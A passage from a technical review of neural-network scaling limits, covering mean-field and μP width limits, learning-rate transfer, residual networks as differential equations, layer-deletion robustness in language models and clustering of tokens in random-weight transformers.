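In the first four cases, the variances add up to about 2 on average, so the average total cannot distinguish them. In the third case, only about two neurons are active however wide the layer is, and the probability that none are is e^(−2), or 14%. This case resembles the earlier sum in which each term had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonzero. The total variance also differs from one random network to the next, with a relative variance of one half that does not shrink as neurons are added.

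Lee and colleagues prove that, as width goes to infinity, either the largest weight in a layer goes to zero and no neuron matters individually, or some neurons keep a nonzero share of the output. In the last three cases in the table, removing the 99% of neurons with the smallest variances would hardly change the output of a wide enough layer, whereas removing 99% of neurons with equal variances would destroy most of the signal.

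All these theorems concern random weights before training, though *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) extends the infinite-variance case to Bayesian learning, in which data change the probabilities of the random networks. Favaro and colleagues cite evidence that the weights of trained networks have heavy tails, as do Lee and colleagues. That makes these limits plausible models of trained networks, but testing them requires checking whether the largest share from any one neuron shrinks as the width increases, which a histogram of weights at one width cannot show.

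### The test on trained networks

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks of many widths trained under μP. They used ResNet-18s on the image datasets CIFAR-5m and ImageNet, four-layer transformers on Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103), and GPT-2-style models on web text. Within each comparison, all networks were trained on the same data in the same order.

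Early in training, the loss curves of sufficiently wide networks nearly coincided on every task. How wide they had to be depended on the task:

- For CIFAR-5m, a width of 128 channels was enough for one full pass through the data.
- For ImageNet, it took about 512 channels for four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images.
- For Wikitext-103, it took a width of about 4,000 for one pass.

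These widths are all within the range that engineers use, but L/n does not predict them. The 128-channel ResNet has an L/n of about 0.14, while the transformer with a width of 4,000 has an L/n of 0.001 and was only just wide enough. Task difficulty and training length evidently matter at least as much as L/n.

Two networks with equal losses can still make mistakes on different inputs, so Vyas and colleagues also compared logits, the raw scores a network gives each possible answer before turning them into probabilities. For individual test images and words, the score of the correct answer approached a common curve as width increased. Over whole test sets, the typical distance between a network's scores and those of the widest network shrank steadily, as did the distance between the scores of networks of successive widths.

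The neurons also behaved as mean-field theory predicts. After training on CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the neurons in the last block no longer followed a bell curve, so the network had learned features. Yet the distribution of these inputs was almost the same at different widths. In the transformers, the attention patterns between words also became nearly identical across widths. This is good evidence that a wide network's average behavior does not depend on its exact number of neurons.

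It depends heavily on the scaling, however. When Vyas and colleagues trained the transformers under the standard parametrization, the widest ones failed to learn at the chosen learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each training step), and the predictions did not consistently approach the widest network's as width increased. On another image task, they compared μP with the scaling that leads to the NTK limit. At the same widths, networks with the NTK scaling were much further from their limit than the μP networks were from theirs, and the wider NTK networks learned more slowly.

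The agreement broke down on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, where narrow networks fell behind as training went on and wider ones kept up for longer. Late in training, the loss closely followed the formula CN^(−β) + D, where N is the width and C, β and D are fitted constants. The existing theory of small corrections predicts β = 1, but the fitted exponents were clearly different from 1 and varied between tasks. So the loss does seem to have an infinite-width limit, D, but a correction proportional to 1/N does not describe how real networks approach it.

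Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks reduces the variation caused by their random starting weights, but a large ensemble of them still did worse than a single wide network. Narrow networks therefore have a bias, as do composite samples that are too small. Vyas and colleagues trace this bias to the kernel. In narrow networks, more of the target function lies in directions that the network learns slowly.

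When networks saw the same 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m many times, the test loss converged, but the training loss did not, even at the largest widths. When networks trained repeatedly on a smaller set with half its labels wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks also did better on the test images than ensembles of wider ones.

In all these results, Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a substitute for an infinitely wide one, which nobody can train. Shrinking differences between successive widths do not guarantee a limit, since the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also shrink while their sum grows forever. The formula they fitted to the loss makes such slow drift unlikely on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. They make no claim about training time growing together with width, which is how companies usually scale up their models.

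### Learning rates that carry over

Under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate changes with width, so engineers must search for it again at each model size. With μP, they can find it on a small model and use a fixed rule to set the rate for a large one. For hidden layers, the rule given in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) is to divide a base learning rate by the width. If a model with a width of 256 trains best at some rate, a model with a width of 4,096 should use one sixteenth of that rate in those layers.

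This often works, which is indirect evidence for a common limit. One likely reason it works involves the sharpness of the loss, its greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss along that direction is λθ²/2, a step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so training diverges when η exceeds 2/λ. If λ is the same at all widths, so is the largest stable learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* cites work from 2024 that found sharpness to be consistent across widths under μP.

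*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width goes to infinity. The proof covers deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that the proof also keeps the input and output layers fixed, and that a rate of convergence is known only for the first training step. There is still no proof for general networks. Other work shows that the leading terms in their training equations do not depend on width under μP, but smaller terms can build up over long training and shift the best learning rate.

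*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recent studies found transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. This fits the results of Vyas and colleagues, whose narrow networks also drifted away from the wider ones late in training.

The evidence from learning rates is weaker than the direct comparison of predictions. A learning rate transfers between two networks if it gives the lowest loss in both, and the networks can share that optimum while differing in almost everything else. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* mentions a large 2024 study that questioned one of μP's assumptions and found a different scaling that worked at least as well. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth.

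### Rare inputs and special neurons

The average over neurons predicts the loss and typical outputs of a family of wide networks that share an architecture, a scaling and a training procedure. It is much less informative about a particular network's response to a rare input or a single unusual neuron.

The mean-field theorem compares the network with the continuum by taking functions of a neuron's parameters, with values between −1 and 1, and averaging them over all neurons. Replacing one neuron changes such an average by at most 2/N, which is 0.0002 for 10,000 neurons, while the error that the theorem allows is at least of order 1/√N, or 0.01. A network can therefore satisfy the theorem with or without one very strange neuron. This does not matter if the neuron's contribution to the output is bounded, as the proof assumes, but if it is unbounded, that neuron could determine the output.

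The experiments miss rare inputs for a similar reason. Vyas and colleagues measured the typical distance between predictions on 1,024 test images for ImageNet and 100 test points for Wikitext-103. An error as large as a typical logit on one of the 1,024 images would raise the root-mean-square error by at most about 3% of that logit. A kind of input that occurs once in a thousand cases has a 90% chance of not appearing among 100 random test points.

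## Deep residual networks with depth treated as time

In a residual network (ResNet), as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the network's output also depends on a sum over its layers. Each layer works on the result of those before it, so the vector follows a path from input to output. If every step is small, a differential equation may describe the path, with depth in the role of time.

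### A layer as a time step

Let hₖ be the residual stream after k of the network's L layers, and θₖ the weights of the next layer. Suppose that each layer makes a small update:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (1/L) f(hₖ, θₖ)

If t = k/L measures depth from 0 to 1, each layer advances t by 1/L, and the change in h divided by the change in t is f. For large L, this becomes

dh/dt = f(h, θ(t))

Researchers call this limit a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The layer formula is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically. If f = h, for example, each layer multiplies h by 1 + 1/L. Starting from 1, ten layers give 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.594 and a hundred give 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.705, while the exact solution is e ≈ 2.718. Using ten times as many layers reduces the error about ninefold. The small ratio here is 1/L, the grain is a single layer, and the averaging volume is a stretch of consecutive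 layers over which h hardly changes.

The continuous-time limit requires the trained weights to approach a smooth function θ(t) as the depth L grows, so that neighboring layers have similar weights. It also requires each layer's update to the hidden state to shrink in proportion to 1/L. The network's design can include the factor 1/L, but training can undo it by enlarging the weights, and ordinary training doesn't force neighboring layers to have similar weights.

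Suppose a network has 10,000 layers. If all the updates point in similar directions, a size of 0.0001 each is enough to move the hidden state h by 1 in total. The path of h is then smooth, and an ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes it.

If the updates point in random directions, they mostly cancel, so updates of size 0.0001 would move h by only about 0.01. Moving h by 1 requires updates of size 1/√L, or 0.01. The path is then jagged, and the limit is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds to the smooth drift a random term that does not average out as layers are added.

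Alternatively, a few layers may keep making updates of size 1 while all the others shrink. The path then jumps at those layers, and neither kind of equation applies.

### The weights of trained networks

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, made the first direct test of these conditions on trained weights. Their fully connected networks had layers of the form

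hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + δₖ σ(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, Aₖ and bₖ contain the weights, and δₖ is a trainable factor. They trained such networks at many depths and measured how δ and A scaled with L. Then they rescaled the weights and checked whether the largest difference between neighboring layers shrank as depth grew.

Some networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, with a single δ for all layers. Others used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink, with a separate δ for each layer. Cohen and colleagues trained both kinds on an artificial problem with 10 inputs and on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits reduced to 25 numbers per image. Where the table gives two exponents, they come from these two datasets. They also trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

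| Network | Depths | Scaling with depth L | Rescaled differences between neighbors | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 to 10,321 | δ as L^(−0.7), A as L^(−0.2) or L^(−0.3) | Shrink as L^(−0.5) | ODE |
| ReLU | 3 to 10,321 | Smooth part of δA as L^(−0.8) or L^(−0.9) | Grow as L^(0.2) or L^(0.4) | SDE |
| Convolutional | 8 to 121 | Largest weights constant or as L^(−0.1) | Do not vanish | Neither |

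Only the tanh networks satisfied the smoothness assumption, and they did so without any penalty encouraging it. Their limiting equation differs from the usual neural ODE because it is linear in h. A shrinks along with δ, so the input to tanh goes to zero, where tanh(x) is approximately x. A network that obeyed this equation exactly could compute only a linear function of its input plus a constant.

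In the ReLU networks, the weights consisted of a smooth trend across layers plus a noisy part. When Cohen and colleagues removed the noisy part, the loss rose about tenfold, whereas the same operation made no difference to the tanh networks. The trained ReLU networks evidently depended on the differences between neighboring layers. An SDE is the best candidate for their limit, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers only smooth functions, so it does not apply directly to ReLU.

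The way the convolutional networks failed suggests that some layers dominate. As depth increased from 8 to 121 layers, the largest weights shrank by a quarter at most, while the sum of squares over all layers stayed about the same. If all layers had contributed equally, the largest layer's share of that sum would have fallen by a factor of 15. A companion paper, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), likewise concludes that a finite number of weights keep a constant size as depth grows. But 8 to 121 layers is a short range for fitting exponents, and the networks lacked the normalization layers of a standard ResNet.

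The exponents in the table also depend partly on how the experimenters initialized the networks. *Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports experiments with 8 to 1,024 layers. When δ was initially proportional to L^(−0.5), it kept roughly that scaling throughout training. The combined exponent of δ and the weights after training was about twice the initial exponent of δ, whatever the initial scaling of the weights. An initial exponent of 0.5 for δ therefore gives a combined exponent near 1, as it should be for a stable limit.

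### Averaging over layers instead of neurons

Training normally starts from independent random weights, so neighboring layers have nothing in common at first. Earlier proofs of an ODE limit avoided this problem by starting with related weights in different layers. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, found a way to keep independent starting weights. He considered layers that each contain M units, such as neurons or attention heads:

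hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ φ(hₖ, zⱼₖ)

Here φ is the output of a unit and zⱼₖ are the weights of unit j in layer k. In a stretch of m layers that is short compared with the whole depth, h hardly changes. The stretch therefore adds up mM independent terms, all evaluated at nearly the same h, and their sum is close to its mean. The limit is

dh/dt = E[φ(h, Z(t))]

where E is the average over Z(t), the random weights of a unit at depth t. Only the distribution of the weights has to vary smoothly with depth. The weights themselves can differ completely from one layer to the next. During training, the units influence one another only through sums over many units, so they stay nearly independent, much as in the mean-field limit over neurons.

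Neighboring layers don't have to be of the same kind. A transformer, for example, alternates attention layers with layers of ordinary neurons. If their updates are f/L and g/L, a pair of layers advances t by 2/L and adds (f + g)/L, so the limiting equation has the arithmetic mean (f + g)/2 on its right-hand side. By contrast, the effective stiffness of a bar pulled across its layers is the harmonic mean of the layers' stiffnesses.

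After a fixed number of training steps, the distance between the network and its limit is, with high probability, at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

The term 1/L is the error of Euler's method. The other term is the usual sampling error for an average over LM units, which is why Chizat calls LM the effective width. Even a network with one unit per layer approaches the limit as its depth grows. An earlier bound had 1/√M in place of this sampling term, so it was small only for wide layers, however deep the network was.

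Chizat tested the formula by training small tanh networks for 100 steps on ten random examples. The errors closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), with the two constants adjusted by hand. This expression gives an error of 0.0235 for 100 layers of one unit each, nearly all of it from sampling, and 0.0037 for 100 layers of 100 units each.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs, smooth losses, and a φ whose value and slope change at a limited rate. The initial weights must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, which excludes the heavy-tailed weights for which a single neuron's contribution can remain non-negligible at infinite width. Each unit's contribution is of order 1/(LM), so no unit can dominate a large network.

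The factor in front of the sum again determines which limit applies. If α/(LM) replaces 1/(LM) and α grows with the size of the network, the weights barely move, as in the neural tangent kernel limit, though h can still change a lot. The bound becomes 1/α + 1/L + α/√(LM). When α reaches √(LM), the random initial updates no longer cancel, and the first pass through the network follows an SDE.

### Larger networks and realistic training

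In a real model, the number of channels D grows too. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let depth, the number of neurons per layer and the number of channels all go to infinity. For residual layers with M neurons, their bound is of order

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

With L = 100 layers, D = 10,000 channels and M = 35,000 neurons per layer, the terms are 0.01, 0.053 and 0.01. The proof requires D/(LM) to go to zero, M to grow at least in proportion to D, and log L to grow at most in proportion to M. The Llama 3 language models fit this pattern. They have three to four neurons per channel, and D/(LM) falls as the models get larger. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the random initialization, and the channels of the residual stream behave like independent draws from one distribution.

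These figures leave out an unknown constant, which grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps multiplied by the number of examples. Chaintron and colleagues found that errors in the residual stream followed the predicted rate in their experiments, but they trained those networks for only 15 steps on ten examples. They expect that a more careful proof would improve the constant. The current theorem shows which shapes of network have a limit, but it gives no usable error estimate for a language model after a full training run.

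Convergence is also slow. With the best possible network shape, the bound falls only as P^(−1/6), where P is the total number of parameters, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. The network's output seems to converge somewhat faster than its residual stream, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture a rate of P^(−1/5) for the output, which would reduce the factor to 32.

Most large language models train with AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, proved a limit for this method. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer, the root-mean-square error over random starts is at most of order

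1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H)

With 100 layers and 100 heads, the two terms are 0.01 and about 0.02. A bound like Chizat's would give 0.01 for the second. But the looser bound covers the worst possible input of limited size, including inputs that were not in the training data, and it does not get worse for longer texts. It therefore covers rare inputs that experiments on a few test examples can miss.

The proof relies heavily on weight decay. AdamW's updates are bounded, so the decay outweighs them when weights are very large, and all weights stay within a fixed range throughout training. Each head's contribution is therefore at most of order 1/(LH). However, the range is wide because it is inversely proportional to the decay rate, so in a finite network it would probably not exclude one weight that is far larger than the rest.

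Gibson and Reisinger also simplify by assuming that the transformer has only attention layers and no normalization, that the initial weights are bounded, and that the number of training steps is fixed. Every token in their transformer can attend to every other one, as in BERT and many image models, whereas in models that generate text each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Time steps or an averaging ensemble

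A language model could use its layers as time steps, with each layer performing one short segment of the overall transformation. Alternatively, each layer could roughly approximate the whole transformation and contribute 1/L of its estimate, where L is the number of layers, so that the layers' errors partly cancel. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) call this ensemble averaging in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In both cases, each layer's update should be small and shrink as the network gets deeper, but the two cases differ in how the loss should fall with depth.

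Euler's method makes an error of about 1/L² in each of the L layers. If these errors are independent, they add up to √L/L² = L^(−3/2). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/L³. In an ensemble, each layer contributes an error of about 1/L, so the errors add up to √L/L = 1/√L and the loss falls only as 1/L.

Liu and colleagues confirmed both rates in small networks of 6 to 48 layers trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When all layers of the 128-layer network were identical, the path was smooth and the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When those layers had independent random weights, the exponent was about 1.

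They then fitted the losses of about 200 language models from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments with separate terms for width, depth and amount of data. The depth term fell with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which fits an ensemble much better than converged time steps. This is not conclusive, because the exponent also started near 1 in the small networks with a smooth path. It stayed near 1 for longer when the correct answers had probabilities close to 1, which slowed training. A language model that had not finished training might therefore have the same exponent even if its layers worked as time steps.

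The residual stream gives more direct evidence. In Pythia-410m, an open 24-layer language model, the first and last layers each turned the residual stream vector by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between made small, roughly equal turns, and in deeper Pythia models these turns were smaller in proportion to 1/L. The updates of neighboring layers were only weakly correlated in these models, whereas on a smooth path they would point in nearly the same direction. For the remaining 0.4% of tokens, usually the first tokens of documents, the vector almost stopped turning in the middle layers.

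Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude other mechanisms. They also suggest that the layers may form several groups that do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups without adding new jobs.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, looked for the origin of the 1/L in a simplified transformer. The network had to find the two items in its input that were most similar to a query and average their labels. Its layers all read the same unchanged input, so its output was exactly the average of L separate predictions. The squared error of such an average is

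C + (A − C)/L

where A is the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the mean product of the errors of two different layers. As with any average of correlated terms, adding more of them cannot bring the error below C.

In the trained networks, C and A − C both settled at constant values as depth grew, which produced the 1/L decline. The shared error C arose because attention could not reliably put exactly half its weight on each of the two correct items. When Peng and colleagues replaced the usual attention with a linear version, which cannot pick out individual items, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. But the network was an ensemble by design, so the experiment better explains how errors in an ensemble behave than why language models would form one.

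### Which layers a language model can lose

If each layer contributes about 1/L of the total, deleting one should do little harm. This holds for most layers but not the first. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any other single layer barely raised the perplexity of the transformer it examined. Work on image ResNets found the same pattern in 2016.

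In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. When the change didn't involve the outermost layers, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without further training, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in the Pythia models but did little damage in GPT-2.

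Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the input step that turns each token into a vector, since later layers cannot work without its output. Some early layers also create extreme activations. A continuum description can therefore apply at most to the middle of the network. The ends need separate treatment, as do the grains of a beam directly under the point of a needle pressed into it.

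Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. This does not distinguish between treating layers as time steps and treating them as an ensemble, because both interpretations predict it. Deleting a layer removes a contribution of order 1/L. Swapping two layers keeps both contributions and only slightly changes each layer's input, which changes the result by order 1/L².

Copying one layer's weights over its neighbor's is a better test of smoothness. If the weights vary smoothly with depth, the copy should do almost as well as the original. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured how much such changes altered a model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, 22 of the 23 neighboring pairs had a divergence below 0.10, and the most interchangeable layers clustered between layers 3 and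 12, counting from 0. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2.

In Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers, the average for neighboring pairs was 1.13, with each pair scored in its worse direction. Swapping layers was less harmful than copying them in every model Garcia tested. So neighboring layers in Qwen3-8B can often trade places even though they are not alike. This is hard to reconcile with smooth weights, but it fits layers that make different contributions to a common sum.

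Garcia also used each test to choose which layers to delete from a model. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose several times less with the swapping test than with the copying test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to about the same loss of quality.

Even in the middle of a network, some layers matter more than others. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that 21 of the 31 layers tested in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B could each be deleted on its own without raising perplexity by 0.5 or more. Deleting several layers at once is much riskier. When Garcia deleted the layers that looked safest in Qwen3-8B, deleting one raised perplexity by 2.5% and deleting three raised it by 10.2%.

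The choice of layers matters even more. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, deleting the last four layers raised perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and to 2,467 in a Qwen model. Three random deletions of four layers from the Mistral model gave perplexities between 8.7 and 134.7, so the number of deleted layers alone does not predict perplexity.

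## Limit theorems for transformers with random weights

Attention makes each token's residual stream depend on those of other tokens, so the tokens move through the layers like interacting particles. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues used this picture in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* to show that tokens cluster over long times, and Rigollet (2025) studied the continuum limits of this particle system in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*. The early clustering results assume the same weights in every layer, whereas an untrained transformer has different random weights in each.

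### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, draw new random weights for every layer and every head. Their transformer has only attention layers. Each token is a vector xᵢ with d entries and length 1, so it is a point on a sphere, and a layer moves it by the rule

xᵢ → N[ xᵢ + (η/H) Σₕ Vₕ aₕ(xᵢ) ]

Here H is the number of heads, η is the step size, and N rescales the result to length 1. For token i, head h computes a weighted average of all tokens, aₕ(xᵢ), and the value matrix Vₕ turns this average into an update. A second random matrix determines how well two tokens match. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the average favors the best matches.

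The update from one head is the sum of its mean over all possible weights and a random deviation of typical size σ. Averaging over H heads reduces the deviation to σ/√H. Over L layers, the mean parts add up in proportion to ηL, while the independent deviations add up to only ησ√(L/H). With t = ηL and α = ησ²/H, this random total equals √(tα). Koubbi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If tα goes to zero, the noise vanishes and the tokens follow an ordinary differential equation.
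- If tα stays of order 1, the noise survives and the limit is a stochastic differential equation.
- If tα grows without limit, the noise swamps everything else.

For example, with 100 layers of 10 heads each, a step size of 1/100 and σ = 1, the random fluctuations add up to 1/√1000, or about 0.03, while the mean motion is of order 1. The product LH is the total number of heads, just as Chizat's effective width is the total number of units. The limit is homogenization in the same sense as for the layered bar, and the effective property is the mean update of a head.

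Standard initialization gives the value matrices a mean of zero, so the mean motion vanishes. Each layer then has to move a token by about 1/√L for the layers to have a noticeable combined effect, as with random updates in a residual network. This requires η to be about √(H/L), so an untrained transformer of this kind is in the second case, where the noise remains in the limit.

### Noise that all tokens share

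The theorem compares the expected value of any smooth function of the token positions in the network and in the limit. The difference is at most

C e^(Ct) η (t + 1) max(1, α)

where C does not depend on η, α or the depth. The expectation runs over the random weights. In the first case nearly every random network sends a text along the same path, so one network is representative of the rest. In the second case the theorem predicts only a distribution of paths. Two networks with different random weights move the same tokens to different places however deep they are, so the token positions are not self-averaging. The bound also gives no practical error estimate, because the proof's bounds on the smoothness of attention grow as fast as β¹⁰ and d⁵.

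All tokens in a layer pass through the same random matrices, so their random displacements are correlated. If each token had independent noise, the distribution of a large number of tokens would follow a deterministic equation. Koubbi and colleagues prove that with common noise, the distribution stays random even for infinitely many tokens.

### How random layers pull tokens together

The overlap g of two tokens is their inner product, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When β = 0, attention weights all tokens equally, so every token receives the same random displacement δ. In many dimensions δ is nearly perpendicular to any given token, and adding it and rescaling changes the overlap to

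(g + |δ|²)/(1 + |δ|²)

An overlap of 0.1 and a displacement of length 0.1 give 0.11/1.01, or about 0.109. Random layers thus bring tokens together even though no single layer has a preferred direction. As the tokens align, their average gets longer, and so does δ. For the mean overlap u this leads to

du/dτ = u(1 − u), with τ = η²L/H

A mean overlap u that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.23 at τ = 1, where the layers together move a token by a distance of order 1, and reaches 0.9 at about τ = 4.4. Koubbi and colleagues prove that u follows this curve if β is small, d is large and all overlaps are positive at the start. Random fluctuations around the curve shrink as 1/√d, so all wide random networks have nearly the same mean overlap even though their token positions differ.

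With larger β, two tokens receive different displacements δ₁ and δ₂. If these have the same length |δ|, the overlap changes by about ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ − g|δ|², where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The tokens therefore approach each other only if their displacements are more closely aligned than the tokens are. Suppose that all pairs of tokens have the same overlap and each token attends to just one other. Two tokens then usually attend to different targets, whose overlap is also g, so the overlap between the two tokens does not change on average. They move closer only when they attend to the same target, which has a probability of about 1/n for n tokens. With 1,000 tokens and an overlap of 0.1, this makes the collapse about 100 times slower than under uniform attention.

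The evidence for this slowdown is weaker than for the collapse. The error bound for equal overlaps is useful only while β²n/d stays bounded. Under that condition, with weights of the usual size, the attention scores differ by at most about 1/√n, so attention is nearly uniform. For long texts, the limiting equation predicts the slowdown, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Koubbi and colleagues have another result for infinitely many tokens, in which the overlaps barely change until τ is about d. It requires β to be much larger than d², which is a million for d = 1,000. It also assumes that the tokens stay spread over the whole sphere, which they consider plausible but do not prove.

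### Tokens that end up opposite

Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, make only the value matrices random and keep the matrices that determine the attention weights fixed. With steps of size 1/√L, they also obtain a stochastic differential equation with common noise. The limit depends on the entries of the value matrices only through their variance, as long as the entries are independent and bounded with mean zero.

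For two tokens, and with the inner product as the measure of how well they match, they solve the long-time behavior exactly. The tokens either merge or end up on opposite sides of the sphere. If

d − 2 ≥ cosh(2β), where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2

they always merge. Otherwise both outcomes have a positive probability. The threshold for β is about 1.4 in 10 dimensions and 4.5 in 4,096 dimensions. If the value matrix is instead the identity in every layer, two tokens practically always merge.

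The rule for overlaps explains the difference. At large β, two nearly opposite tokens each attend mostly to themselves, so the same random matrix gives them nearly opposite displacements, which keeps them apart. At fixed β and large d, the tokens merge, which agrees with the collapse that Koubbi and colleagues found.

Fedorov and colleagues simulated 40,000 pairs of tokens for each setting in 4 to 10 dimensions and found the transition close to the predicted threshold. Opposite pairs also formed among three or more tokens, though there is no proof for that case. These results describe the final state after unlimited depth. Real networks stop much earlier, and Fedorov and colleagues cite 2022 experiments that found only partial clustering with steps of size 1/√L.

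### From averaging to selection

So far β has appeared as a setting of the whole network. In a single head, it decides whether attention averages over the text at all. The head compares a query vector q with n key vectors xⱼ, one for each token, and gives key j the weight

Aⱼ = exp(β⟨q, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨q, xₖ⟩)

If all the vectors have length 1, no attention weight can exceed e^(2β)/n. For β = 1 this bound is about 7.4/n, so in a text of a million tokens even a perfect match gets less than a hundred-thousandth of the total weight. β therefore has to grow with n if attention is to pick out individual tokens in ever longer texts.

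Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, calculate how fast, for keys drawn independently from one distribution on the sphere. Let T = 1 − ⟨q, x⟩, which is half the squared distance between key and query. The weight falls as e^(−βT), so only keys with T up to about 1/β count. They lie within a distance of about β^(−1/2) from the query. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of keys in this window is roughly

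m = n β^(−(d−1)/2)

The critical value of β, at which m is about 1, is n^(2/(d−1)). Ignoring constants, for n = 1,000,000 keys this is about 32 when d = 9 and 1,000,000 when d = 3. If β is well below the critical value, every weight goes to zero as n grows, while if β is well above it, the closest key receives nearly all the weight.

Unlike the neurons in a layer, these keys have real distances between them, so the condition for scale separation applies almost word for word. The grain size l is the distance from the query to its nearest key, about n^(−1/(d−1)). The averaging length L is the radius of the window, β^(−1/2), and the size of the structure is that of the sphere, which is 1. The inequality l ≪ L ≪ L_mac then becomes

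1 ≪ β ≪ n^(2/(d−1))

In this range, the head averages the keys near the query. If V is the identity, this average pulls the token toward denser regions of tokens, which is another cause of clustering. Bruno and colleagues compare this effect to heat flow running backward, because concentrations sharpen instead of spreading out.

A local average can still be too noisy to predict. Its systematic shift away from the query is of order 1/β, and its random error is of order 1/√(βm), where m is the number of keys that contribute appreciably. For a million keys in 9 dimensions and β = 10, m is about 100, the shift is about 0.1, and the random error is about 0.03. The shift and the error become equal at β = n^(2/(d+1)), which is about 16 here. For β between 16 and 32, the random error is larger than the shift, although no single key dominates yet.

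For large β, the output tends to Vq on both sides of the critical value, since the keys that contribute significantly to it all lie close to the query. The threshold appears in the attention weights and in the small displacement of the output from Vq.

### The critical regime

At the critical value, a few keys keep a sizable share of the weight. When d = 3, T is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, which makes the calculation easy. Among a million keys, the smallest values of T are two millionths apart on average. With β = 500,000, a gap of that size reduces the weight by a factor of e. If all gaps were equal, the three closest keys would get 63%, 23% and 9% of the weight, and the dominance share would be about 86%.

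The actual gaps are random, and so are the shares. The second key gets more than 90% of the first key's weight in a tenth of texts, and less than 10% in another tenth. This scatter doesn't shrink in longer texts if β grows in proportion to n. Two texts drawn from the same distribution can therefore produce quite different attention patterns, which can't be predicted from any average over the keys.

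Bruno and colleagues confirmed the regimes in simulations with artificial keys in 3 and 5 dimensions. In their theory, if the keys lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface that passes through the query, then d, which determines the exponent, is the dimension of that surface. Weak dependence between keys changes little.

The formula fails, however, unless n is enormous for the dimension. Attention heads often compare queries and keys in 128 dimensions, where the formula gives a critical β of about 1.2 for a million keys. At that value no weight can exceed 12/n, so attention is still almost uniform. The closest of a million randomly directed keys has an overlap of only about 0.4 with the query, so the window around the query contains no keys.

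Other assumptions about the scores lead to other laws. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) explains two of these laws by the gaps between the highest scores. The gaps stay fixed in a simple geometric model but shrink as 1/√(log n) for Gaussian scores.

| Scores of the keys | Critical β | Value for a million keys |
|---|---|---|
| One key leads all others by 1 | log n | 14 |
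| Gaussian with standard deviation 1 | √(2 log n) | 5 |
| Uniform keys, d = 9 | n^(1/4) | 32 |
| Uniform keys, d = 3 | n | 1,000,000 |

For random keys in 128 dimensions, the scores are nearly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the second row is the better guide. It gives a critical β of about 60.

### What changes with training

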